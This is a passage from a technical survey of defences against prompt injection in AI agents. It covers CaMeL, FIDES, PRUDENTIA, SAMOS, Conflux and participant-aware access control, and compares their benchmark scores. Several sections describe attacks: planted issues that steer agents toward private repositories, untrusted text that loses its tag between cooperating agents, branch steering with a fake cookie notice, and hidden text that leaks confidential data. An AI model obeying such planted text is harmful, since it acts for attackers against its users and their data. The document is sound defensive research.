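3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
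5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

CaMeL's designers call these tags capabilities. Unlike Hardy's capabilities, they describe a value and don't grant access to anything.

In the example of the emailed file, the address would carry a tag showing that it came from the document, and a policy could refuse to send to any address that came from an untrusted source. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a formal version of this, in which an address that the quarantined model extracts from an untrusted email stays untrusted wherever the program uses it.

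CaMeL could also make the check that was missing when Omar's assistant handled Dana's ticket. Suppose the program looks up the customer named in the ticket, and Dana names someone else. The other customer's record would list support staff and that customer as its permitted readers, and a draft based on the record would inherit the list. A policy could then block the assistant from posting the draft where Dana can read it, even though Omar is allowed to read the record and reply to Dana.

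### How FIDES hides text from its planner

CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole program before any tool runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that plans one step at a time. Each tool result has an integrity label and a secrecy label, which FIDES compares much as GitHub's gateway does. If a result is less trusted or more secret than what the planner has seen so far, FIDES can store it in a variable and show the planner only the variable's name. It can do this field by field, so the planner might see an email's date but not its body.

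The planner can do three things with a hidden value:

- It can pass the variable to a tool without opening it.
- It can ask a quarantined model a question about the value. The answer goes into another variable.
- It can open the variable. Everything the planner decides afterwards then has the label of the text it has read.

Costa and colleagues define two basic policies. An action with consequences must come from a planner that has read only trusted text, and data may be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both.

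Sometimes the planner needs to know something about untrusted text before it can choose the next step. A user might ask FIDES to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The quarantined model can answer yes or no, and the planner reads that answer. If it is yes, a second query extracts the date and the participants, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading them. The yes or no comes from untrusted text, but a policy can accept it because one bit is too little to carry an instruction.

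### Two requests on a code host

Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to label the open issues by component. CaMeL's privileged model can write the whole program in advance. The program fetches the open issues, has the quarantined model choose one component from a fixed list for each, and adds that label to the issue. The issue numbers come from the code host's own records, so an issue's author can't redirect the label to another issue. If the quarantined model reads each issue separately, a planted instruction can at most put a wrong label on the issue that contains it. FIDES can do the task in much the same way if its policy accepts an untrusted choice from the list.

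The list should contain only component names, for the same reason that a triage agent on GitHub shouldn't be able to apply approval labels.

The maintainer then asks the agent to fix the bug described in one of those issues. A developer would read the report, guess which file is at fault, run a test and decide what to do next from the result. CaMeL has to write its program before any of this information is available. It could write a general one that uses the quarantined model to identify the relevant files, fetches them, requests a corrected version, runs the tests and opens a pull request. That might work for a simple bug. But if a failed test shows that the agent needs a tool the program never calls, the agent can't add the call.

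The corrected code would also come from a model that had read the stranger's issue, so a policy that keeps untrusted text out of the code would block every fix. Allowing that text means relying on someone to review the pull request. CaMeL would still prevent the issue from adding a call that opens a private repository or sends an email.

FIDES can open the issue and adapt its plan, but its policy then blocks actions with consequences, such as uploading the fix, unless a person approves them. Costa and colleagues saw the same blocking when they tested a banking assistant. Many of the test tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked the resulting payments, as designed.

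Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement for coding agents that use outside documentation. The quarantined model converts the documentation into a formal description of the available functions, with limits such as 30 characters for a function's name. The coding agent sees only that description, without the original explanations and examples. Converting a bug report this way would remove more of its value, because the explanation is usually the useful part.

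### What the AgentDojo benchmark measures

These systems are usually tested on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases (*AgentDojo*, 2024). The tasks take place in four simulated settings: an office workspace with email and files, a bank, a travel service and Slack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that each security test combines an ordinary task with an attacker's goal, and places the attacker's text where outside text would naturally appear, such as in an email. After the run, code checks what the agent did, such as whether it sent a message or moved money, so the score doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

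Costa and colleagues ran FIDES and an undefended agent on GPT-4o. The table shows the tasks each completed without an attack, and the share of tasks in which the agent must see tool results before choosing its next step.

| Setting | Undefended | FIDES with policy checks | Tasks that depend on tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
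| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The undefended agent carried out 152 attacks, while FIDES carried out none. FIDES's task completion dropped most in banking and Slack, where the next step often depends on what the agent reads. Some of the remaining drop came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

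With the policy checks turned off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because the planner could open untrusted text and continue with the task. The protection therefore comes from the checks, and hiding text in variables lets the agent finish more tasks while they are on. GPT-4o with labels and checks but no hidden variables completed only 20% of the Slack tasks.

The score of zero also depends on the labels. AgentDojo doesn't supply any, so Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. An organisation can't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and if it mislabels a field as trusted, the planner reads whatever an attacker puts there.

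According to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL has a near-zero attack success rate on AgentDojo, and its utility remains high. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on an extension of AgentDojo in which several agents work together. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it. The researchers configured no policies, so this reduction came from the separation alone.

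### A planner that knows the rules

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that comparisons like the one for GPT-4o exaggerate how much systems such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce an agent's usefulness. They put the loss in completed tasks at up to 30%, but point out that the undefended agent in these comparisons acts without asking for approval. Real products often require a person to approve actions with consequences, and a system that checks labels can skip that step when an action satisfies the policy.

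PRUDENTIA is built on FIDES and gives the planner the policies that apply and its current label. The planner must explain why it needs to open a variable before doing so. It can also ask the user to endorse the text, which then counts as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals.

Kolluri and colleagues tested four agents on AgentDojo without attacks, using GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, and counted the approvals each agent needed for the tasks it completed.

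| Agent | Completed with approvals allowed | Completed with no approval | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended planner; a person approves every action with consequences | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| The same planner with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Without any approvals, PRUDENTIA completed about as many tasks as the undefended planner did with all its approvals. But the benefit depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed 42.5% of tasks without approval, while FIDES completed 50.3%.

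Another test used a simulated GitLab site with attacks planted in its issues. The user asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, which doesn't require reading the text. Across four models, attacks diverted the undefended agent in 15% to 29% of cases but never diverted PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA needed no approvals, and with every model it completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agent, because the planted text could no longer confuse the planner.

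For the bug-fixing request, the maintainer could read and endorse the issue, and PRUDENTIA could then plan freely from its text. This removes most of the inconvenience, but the agent's safety then depends on the maintainer's review, and the maintainer may miss hidden text.

### When the plan has to change

AgentDojo contains few tasks like the bug fix. By Li and colleagues' count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. This category is narrower than Costa and colleagues' category of tasks that depend on tool results. Li and colleagues therefore built AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, daily life and GitHub project management. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and includes at least one step that depends on a helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a checkout page telling the customer to log in.

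CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models tested: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks and carried out 38% of the attacks. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but this is little evidence of its security, because an agent that completes no tasks has few chances to do harm.

The benchmark contains only the kind of task that CaMeL's design rules out, so the result doesn't predict how often CaMeL would fail in ordinary use. The researchers also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which is the usual way to handle such tasks. DRIFT, a system that makes a plan first but can revise it, completed 30% of the tasks with GPT-4o and let through 0.8% of the attacks. A system can therefore allow some flexibility with little loss of security, although DRIFT still completed far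 fewer tasks than the undefended agent.

A planner can also prepare for more situations. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a desktop by looking at the screen. Their planner writes a program with a branch for each situation it expects, and the quarantined model identifies which one has occurred. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 213 lines, compared with 5 calls and 52 lines for CaMeL on AgentDojo. With five attempts at each task, the system kept up to 57% of the performance a leading model had without the defense. A planner could use branches the same way to fix a bug if it can guess the likely causes before reading the bug report.

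### Tokens, money and time

Separating planning from reading untrusted text requires extra calls to the quarantined model and longer instructions for the planner. Kolluri and colleagues estimated the cost of an AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. Their baseline was an agent that tracks labels but hides nothing.

| Setting | Labels only | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0.38 cents | 1.54 cents | 3.86 cents |
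| Slack | 0.51 cents | 2.21 cents | 4.72 cents |
| Travel | 1.07 cents | 3.28 cents | 6.29 cents |
| Workspace | 1.04 cents | 1.67 cents | 3.92 cents |

FIDES cost between 1.6 and 4.3 times as much as the baseline. In banking, the average input grew from about 1,000 tokens to 7,700 with FIDES and 22,600 with PRUDENTIA, but the provider had cached most of these tokens and charged less for them. The researchers did not try to reduce the cost. A few cents is a small price for a task that saves an employee several minutes, but it could add up for a project that runs an agent on every new issue.

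Foerster and colleagues compared CaMeL and FIDES on desktop tasks. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and FIDES used 29.6 times as many. FIDES used more than CaMeL because it sends the planner the full history at every step, while CaMeL plans once. The gap would probably be smaller on a code host, where tasks need fewer steps.

CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defences that filter text or change the prompt, because CaMeL has to write a program, interpret it, rewrite it after errors and call the quarantined model. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) compared CaMeL with other defences on only the smaller of two test sets because running CaMeL on both was impractical.

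CaMeL may run most of a program before a policy blocks the last step. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on CaMeL, reduces this wasted work by checking the program before any tool starts. It uses rules about the whole run, such as a rule that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without approval. If the program breaks a rule, the planner receives an example of the violation and tries again. The check simplifies loops, so it can reject a safe program. CaMeL still has to check the actual values during the run.

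### Passing work between agents

CaMeL's separation can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, all using CaMeL and GPT-5.2. One could query a database, another could send notifications, and a third divided the work between them. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack.

An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The database agent and the coordinator both treated the text as data, and their programs didn't change. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the planted text lost its tag when the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

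ServiceNow's agents have no such separation, but adding CaMeL to each of them would not solve this problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose sending instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so that the receiving planner sees only the instructions. This reduced successful attacks from 0.2% to zero. Agents also completed fewer tasks, though the drop was modest with the strongest models.

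### SAMOS: labels on MCP tools

CaMeL and FIDES both require a new planner and labels on individual pieces of data. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, proposes a simpler system, SAMOS, that keeps the existing planner and labels the tools. A developer or administrator marks the data each tool reads and writes as high or low in confidentiality. A gateway between the agent and its MCP servers tracks the session's confidentiality level and blocks calls that would break the rules.

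Ntousakis applies SAMOS to the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated on GitHub's MCP server. When the agent lists the issues of a public repository, the gateway gives the session a low level. The planted issue then leads the agent to try to access a private repository, and the gateway refuses the call.

This works only if the gateway can identify the repository as private, but GitHub's function for reading files works on both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests changing the function to report which kind of repository it read from, or splitting it into two functions with different labels. Either change requires work on the server, which already has information about whether the repository is private.

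SAMOS would be easier to add to an existing product than CaMeL, because every call already passes through the MCP connection. But like Invariant Labs' one-repository rule, it would block some legitimate tasks that need two repositories. Its labels cover only confidentiality, so a planted issue could still make the agent damage the public project. Ntousakis presents only this one case, with no measurements of how many attacks or legitimate tasks SAMOS would block.

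### False values and permitted branches

Even when the separation works, an attacker can influence the values the quarantined model returns. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, an email could make the model return an empty summary, which FIDES would send to the right person. A user who relied on the summary would be misled even though no policy had failed.

False values can also cause data leaks if the policy is too permissive. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests, a tool that sends data out needs to satisfy only one of FIDES's two basic policies. Suppose Omar's assistant plans a reply without opening Dana's ticket, and a false value leads it to fetch another customer's record. The planner has read only trusted text, so the policy would allow the reply. Requiring both policies would stop the leak, but it would also block some messages Omar meant to send.

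An attacker can also affect which of the planned branches the program takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Their planner included a step to click away cookie notices. When the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Separating planning from reading didn't prevent this because the click was already in the plan.

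A program might merge a pull request on a code host if the quarantined model finds no problem with it. The model's yes-or-no answer is too short to contain an instruction, but it determines whether an attacker's code enters the project. A short answer is therefore safe only if every outcome it can select would be acceptable.

Another weak point is that someone has to write the policies. *Agent-Sentry* notes that CaMeL's policies have to cover an application's tools and data before deployment. Foerster and colleagues left policies out because a desktop click has no fixed meaning for a rule to refer to. Policies are more practical on a code host, where functions have clearer meanings, such as adding a label or merging a change. A company with several platforms would still need to update its policies whenever it added a tool or changed permissions. Conflux, by contrast, uses the platform's existing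 permissions and requires that everyone who influenced an action be allowed to take it.

CaMeL and FIDES also assume that the user's request is trustworthy, so neither would have detected that the request in a RovoBlast link came from an attacker.

### Which tasks suit which design

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with current language models. They recommend building agents for particular applications and describe six patterns that prevent untrusted text from triggering harmful actions. The table pairs each pattern with a suitable task on a shared platform.

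| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | Suitable task |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and doesn't see the results | Sending a customer to the right help desk form |
| Plan-then-execute | The model chooses its tool calls before reading any outside text | Emailing today's new tickets to a manager |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each item and returns a restricted answer | Labelling issues by component |
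| Dual LLM | The planner handles outside text only through variables | Sending a colleague a summary of a wiki page |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Copying due dates from a set of tickets into a calendar |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Answering a customer's question from the manual |

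The simpler patterns are easier to check but can do less. For example, an action selector can't combine the results of two searches, while a CaMeL program can. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine ten applications, of which the software engineering agent is among the hardest to secure. They apply only the Dual LLM pattern to it, with strict formatting that removes explanations and examples.

They also recommend combining patterns. For example, in GitHub's setup with a triage agent and separate coding agents, the triage agent could use map-reduce to label every report without supervision. For bugs the project decides to fix, a maintainer could endorse the report's text or rewrite the important details as a new request.

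## Conflux: limiting an action to what every contributing author may do

CaMeL keeps untrusted text from changing an agent's plan, so the agent can't do tasks whose plan depends on that text. Conflux, which Buckley and Schroeder de Witt of the University of Oxford proposed in November 2026, lets any text shape the plan but limits what the agent may do afterwards. An action is allowed only if every principal whose text influenced it may perform that action under the organisation's existing access rules.

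The rule would stop Omar's assistant from marking Dana's invoice as paid when it acts on her ticket, because Dana is not allowed to mark invoices as paid. The rule would work even if nobody recognised her text as an attack.

### The definition and the rule

Write P(u, a) if principal u may perform action a at the moment it runs, and I(a) for the set of all principals whose input influenced a. The action escalates privilege if

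there is some u ∈ I(a) for whom P(u, a) is false.

I(a) includes anyone who supplied a value or whose comment led the agent to pick one tool, recipient or next step over another. Someone in I(a) makes the action an escalation if, and only if, they lack the necessary rights, whether they are a helpful colleague or an attacker.

Software can't observe I(a) directly, so Conflux uses a recorded set, D(a). It contains every author of anything the agent has read during the run, including the invoker's request, and of any value that determines what the action affects. Conflux allows the action only if it knows every member of D(a), the set isn't empty, and P(u, a) holds for each member. The agent's rights are therefore the intersection of the authors' rights. A single text with no recorded author makes the whole set unknown, so Conflux refuses the action. Anything the agent writes during a run inherits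 all of that run's authors.

Since D(a) can only grow during a run, a new author can reduce the agent's rights but never add to them. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also show that no safe rule based only on the recorded authors and the access rules could allow more actions. To safely allow more, a system would need a more precise record of who influenced what.

### Ava, Ben and a long thread

In the paper's main example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status given in a report that Ben wrote. Ben supplies the status but doesn't choose the tool or the customer. The table adds permission sets to the example to show how the result depends on Ben's permissions.

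| | If Ben may update records | If Ben may not |
|---|---|---|
| Ava's permissions | Update record, close ticket | Update record, close ticket |
| Ben's permissions | Update record, edit report | Edit report |
| Permissions they share | Update record | None |
| Result | The agent updates the record | Conflux refuses |

In the second case, Ava could read Ben's report and type the status into the record herself. The agent can do less than the person it works for, even when Ben's report is honest.

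The effect is stronger in a thread with many commenters. Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to read a discussion on a public code host and then act on it. The agent reads the texts in this order:

| Text | What its author may do | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer's request | Label issues, upload code, publish a release | Label issues, upload code, publish a release |
| A developer's comment | Label issues, upload code | Label issues, upload code |
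| A triager's comment | Label issues | Label issues |
| A stranger's comment | None of these | None of these |
| A second comment by the maintainer | All of these | None of these |

Even if the stranger wrote only "thanks", the agent can no longer add a label. The maintainer's second comment doesn't restore the lost rights.

The order in which the agent reads and acts therefore matters. If the maintainer wants a release that doesn't depend on the discussion, the agent can publish it before reading the thread, or read the thread in a separate run whose results never reach the run that publishes. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this exposure planning. The agent has to choose the order before it reads the stranger's comment, or the comment could influence the choice.

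The paper gives an example in which A may perform only one action and B may perform only another, and each action depends on a document written by the person who may perform it. If the agent reads both documents first, it can perform neither action. The paper suggests that the agent read A's document and act on it, then do the same with B's. But under the paper's own rule, A would still be in the recorded set when the agent reached the second action, which A may not perform. The plan works only if the agent handles B's document and action in a separate run that has never seen A's document. If a single action needs both documents, changing the reading order doesn't help.

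### The theorem and its assumptions

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that an action under Conflux never escalates privilege if five assumptions hold:

1. Every action with an outside effect goes through the check.
2. The record of authors is complete. It includes people who influenced only the choice of tool or next step, and it keeps the original authors when someone copies or summarises their text.
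3. The software applies the rule as written.
4. The action that runs is the one that passed the check, and the system checks current permissions again as it runs.
5. Conflux knows the set of authors, and the set isn't empty.

The proof follows a run step by step. Reading a text adds its authors to the recorded set, and a call to the model adds no rights. An action runs only if everyone in the recorded set may perform it. By the second assumption, that set includes everyone who influenced the action, so all of them may perform it. The proof does not rely on the model's behaviour, so it holds even if an attacker controls everything the model proposes.

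*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, a July 2026 paper, illustrates why the fourth assumption is needed. In its example, an agent prepares to deploy some software, and then somebody revokes its only approval. The files and the destination haven't changed, so a check on those alone passes, and the service deploys the software against its owner's policy.

The proof is short because the result follows largely from the assumptions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call the second assumption the most contestable. In their example, an attacker controls a gateway that delivers a trusted colleague's message but holds back one that contradicts it. The record lists only the colleague, although the attacker decided what the model would see.

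### Why the prompt is not enough

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no such rule can block every unauthorised action without also blocking authorised work. They conclude that no such rule can guarantee that an unauthorised action never goes through, which is too strong if taken literally, because a rule that refuses everything does guarantee it, as they acknowledge elsewhere. Even a perfect detector of planted instructions would have this limitation, because an identically worded comment asking for yesterday's release to be withdrawn can be proper from a release manager and improper from a visitor.

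If the platform adds reliable author names to the prompt, the two prompts differ and the proof no longer applies. But a model can give the names too little weight, as experiments on role confusion have found. Ordinary code that looks up the author and the permission doesn't have that weakness.

Access rules alone are not enough either. If Ava may perform two actions and wants only one, her permissions don't show which. Conflux therefore lets the model propose an action and uses code to decide whether to allow it.

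### Older forms of the same rule

Conflux is closely related to Biba's low-water-mark rule, under which a program drops to the integrity level of the least trusted information it reads. Stony Brook Secure Systems Lab's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)* explains that the low-water-mark rule is more usable than Biba's strict rule, which fixes a program's level in advance and forbids some safe operations. But under the low-water-mark rule, a program can lose the right to finish a job it has started. The agent in the thread has the same problem once it reads the stranger's comment.

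Conflux keeps track of which authors wrote the text an agent has read, whereas Biba's rule ranks everyone on a single scale of trust. Conflux therefore suits cases where permissions can't be ranked, such as those of the billing clerk and the system administrator. An agent that has read text by both may neither approve refunds nor change server settings, because only one of them may do each.

Programming languages have used intersection too. *Stack Inspection* describes a check that intersects the rights of all the code on the call stack (the chain of functions waiting for one another to finish) to prevent confused deputy attacks. Code that has finished is no longer on the stack, so the check misses it even if it influenced what happens next. Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, proposed basing a program's rights on the code that had run before. Pistoia,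 Banerjee and Naumann later agreed that this approach was safe but objected that it could stop authorised code from running. The same objection applies to an agent that loses its rights because of a harmless comment it read earlier.

### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab's composite identity for AI agents (GitLab, 2025) already intersects permissions in a commercial product, but only those of the service account and the invoker. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose a comparable check on an agent's own identity and the authority delegated to it.

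GitLab documents no similar check on the people whose text the agent reads. A project's configuration file, for example, can contain commands that run when a flow starts. According to GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution*, these commands run with the credentials of whoever starts the flow, not those of whoever committed the file. Someone who can edit the file can therefore influence what runs with a senior colleague's access. GitLab recommends that designated owners approve changes to the file. Conflux's rule would instead remove any rights that the file's author lacks, at the moment the flow tries to use them.

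An agent's permission check may sometimes include an author's rights by coincidence. GitLab's *DAP reviewer assignment*, an internal work item about choosing reviewers automatically, notes that the human in the composite identity depends on how the run started. If that human also wrote the merge request, the intersection takes the author's permissions into account, but not those of other commenters.

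GitLab treats influence as authorship in another setting. It says it lists the person who started a flow as the author of the resulting merge request because it considers prompting an AI to write code equivalent to writing it. This supports company rules against people approving their own changes. By the same reasoning, a stranger whose issue shaped the code would be an author too, but GitLab doesn't extend the idea that far.

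### Who may see the output

Conflux's central rule is weaker against data theft. Dana and Omar may both reply in Dana's ticket. If support staff wrote another customer's record, they may also reply in the ticket, so the rule doesn't stop the assistant from copying that record into a reply. Likewise, any GitHub user may propose a change to a public project, so the rule would have allowed the pull request that exposed an owner's salary in Invariant Labs' demonstration. Conflux has separate checks on reading, visibility and consent, but the theorem doesn't cover messages or leaks.

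A Microsoft proposal, *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), would address this gap by allowing an assistant to use a document only if everyone involved in the interaction may read it. When Alice asks for a draft reply to Bob, both of them must have access to every passage the assistant retrieves. If Bob copied Charlie on the email, Charlie must have access too. For a shared document, the same requirement applies to everyone who can open it.

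If a passage fails the check, the assistant asks for Alice's explicit consent to use it. An assistant that sends email without her review leaves the passage out.

Bhatt and colleagues also start from the problem that people with different permissions can write identical text. Alice's manager and an outsider could ask for a project's revenue in the same words, and only their identities determine who should get an answer. In their example, hidden text in Bob's email makes the assistant disguise a confidential figure as an ordinary detail of the reply. Alice reads the draft, doesn't notice the figure and sends it. Filters that look for confidential data in the output could miss it too. Checking Bob's access before the model sees the figure removes the need to find it in the output.

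The two rules catch different attacks:

| What planted text leads the agent to do | May every author do this? | May every reader see the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Dana's invoice as paid | No | The agent discloses nothing |
| Copy another customer's record into a reply to Dana | Yes, if staff wrote the record | No |
| Publish private information in a public pull request | Yes | No |
| Make an ordinary ServiceNow user an administrator | No | The agent discloses nothing |

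A platform therefore needs both rules, but the second has its own drawback. Omar's assistant would have to ask him before using internal troubleshooting notes to answer Dana, even though turning such notes into advice for customers is a large part of his job. If the assistant asked about every note, he might stop reading the requests carefully.

Microsoft has deployed part of the proposal in Copilot Tuning, a product that trains models on a company's documents. Only people who may read all of a model's training documents can use that model. This prevents the model from revealing training data to employees who may not read it, but it is separate from the check on documents that an assistant retrieves while drafting a reply.

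### What the evaluations covered

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt tested Conflux mainly on small abstract models, using a program that explores every possible run up to a set length. The program assumes that the agent might propose any action the interface allows, rather than calling a language model, which makes the test demanding. It found no violation in five small configurations. In a separate series of 12 larger configurations, it finished exploring only three to a depth of three steps within a one-hour limit. A second tool checks the rule's logic, but its reference model has just one principal and one action.

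Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also ran Conflux on AgentDojo, using small models and only in read-only runs. These runs can't show whether Conflux blocks a harmful action in practice, because the agent never attempted an action with an outside effect. They make no claim about usefulness and say Conflux may refuse tasks that ought to go ahead.

The closest the paper comes to measuring this drawback is a test of 351 artificial cases. In 208 of them, the agent could complete the task without escalating privilege. Another 48 led to an escalation if the system checked only the requester's permissions, and the rule should block the remaining 95. The table compares three ways of deciding whose permissions count.

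| Whose permissions count | Average number of people | Safe tasks completed | Escalations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person making the request | 1.00 | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have written the text | 8.62 | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who actually contributed | 3.08 | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

The first row resembles the ordinary access check that let Omar's assistant follow Dana's instructions. The other two show the value of precise records. When the system had to guess who had written the text, it refused 35 safe tasks, about one in six. But a task counts as safe in this test only if Conflux's rule permits it. Ava's update based on an honest report by Ben would not count as safe if Ben lacked the right to update records. The perfect score in the last row therefore doesn't measure how much ordinary work the rule would forbid.

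Other designs also lack this kind of evidence. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies, published up to September 2026, of assistants built for one user that came to involve other people. It identified 118 risks, 32 of which (27.1%) had a response that somebody had implemented or tested. More than half of the studies were preprints, and a count of risks in research papers doesn't measure how often those risks occur. The review found no demonstration that controls on authorisation and provenance reliably keep an invalid approval or false evidence from leading to a consequential action. Conflux appeared after the review's cutoff, but its evaluation doesn't demonstrate this either.

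### Incomplete records of authorship

A platform records which account posted a comment, but often not where the words came from. If Ava pastes a customer's email into a ticket, the platform records her as the author. A trusted bot might quote a stranger. With a RovoBlast link, an attacker wrote the question and Atlassian's software attributed it to the employee who clicked. In each case the real author is missing from the recorded set, so the second assumption fails and the theorem gives no protection.

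A cautious system can refuse to act whenever the record is doubtful, but this can block many legitimate actions. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) reports a test of such a policy for agents that store information between runs. The success rate of attacks that passed through the agent's own summaries fell from 78% to zero. However, 74% of attacks still succeeded when a trusted tool repeated the attacker's value, because the value then had a genuine record from a trusted source. The share of legitimate actions allowed despite inconclusive records fell from 100% to zero. The tested design differs from Conflux, but Conflux also refuses every action that depends on a text with no known author.

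Even a complete record of what an agent reads doesn't show which texts affected its answer. *Kairos* (2026), which describes another system that checks an agent's actions from outside, points out that a monitor can observe the agent's inputs and outputs, but not how the agent turns one into the other. The agent's output must therefore carry the labels of everything it has read. Conflux's list of authors grows in the same way. If an agent summarises a thread with 30 commenters, the next agent to read the summary inherits all 30, even if the summary reflects only two of them. Kairos reduces the effect of these extra labels by requiring trusted sources for only some of the values in an action, since a summary of an email naturally contains the email's text.

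Keeping these records also reduces privacy. Chen and colleagues warn that detailed authorisation records leave more lasting information about who requested, approved or contributed to an action.

### Reports from people without write access

Most users who report bugs in a public project can't change its code. Under Conflux, an agent that has read such a report can't change the code either. But most public projects let anyone propose a change, so the agent could still write a fix and submit it for a maintainer to review and merge.

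The rule is a much worse fit for a support desk. Dana asks Omar for a refund because she can't issue one herself. If the assistant has read her ticket, Conflux blocks the refund even if Omar has clearly authorised it, and he has to issue it by hand.

In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) instead argue that a document can supply facts for a decision without having authority to approve it. Dana's ticket could then supply the order number while Omar's instruction authorised the refund. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) describes a way to enforce such a distinction, in which anyone may send the agent messages but a protected action needs current proof that the right principal approved that particular action.

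This rule works better for refunds, but it loses part of Conflux's guarantee. The proof shows only that Omar approved the refund, so Dana's account of her order could still be false. If his approval covers refunds in general, her text can still determine which order the assistant refunds and for how much. The approval therefore has to specify the order and the amount, and Omar has to check both.

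Maintainers on GitHub can already endorse a stranger's issue so that an agent may use it. Conflux lets an endorsement change the recorded authors, but the endorsement can't give anyone a new permission. If a maintainer replaces the stranger in the record, the agent can fix the bug directly. The theorem then protects the project only against the people who remain listed, even though the stranger's words still influence the agent.

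With delegation, Omar could grant Dana the right to one refund on one order, with an expiry date. The agent could then issue the refund with both of them still listed as authors. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt specify such grants but haven't enabled them in the running system, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

### Authors who have the necessary rights

Conflux doesn't try to stop people from misusing permissions they already have. If Ben has permission to update customer records and writes a false status in his report, the agent might copy it into the record. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgement manipulation, in which content steers an agent's reasoning without giving it an instruction. Someone who has taken over Ben's account could do the same.

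The access rules may also be too coarse. Permission to issue refunds doesn't make every amount or recipient acceptable. Conflux can check individual values, but only those that a developer has marked as important.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) analyses runs that break a policy even though every step passes its own check. For example, an agent might make several small disclosures, each within a person's consent, that together reveal more than the person agreed to. Conflux checks one action at a time, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt leave collusion between authorised principals to a separate policy.

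Many of these attackers could have done the same damage without the assistant. Ben could have entered the false status himself, but the change would have appeared under his name. When he works through Ava's agent, an ordinary log may show only that her agent updated the record. An investigator could at least see from Conflux's list of authors that the agent had read Ben's report first.

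## Approval prompts and their cost to users

Conflux blocks an action when one of the authors behind it lacks the necessary rights. Most commercial agents instead ask a person and go ahead if that person agrees. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask for this kind of approval. None of the 21 let users label data by how much they trust its source.

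When asked for approval, a user can tell the assistant whether they want a particular action, which permissions don't record. Omar is allowed to reply to any customer, but only he knows whether he wants to send a given reply. To answer well, though, he has to understand the prompt and have time to read it.

### What the person sees

Suppose Omar's assistant follows the instructions in Dana's ticket, drafts a reply that contains another customer's data, and asks Omar for approval before posting it.

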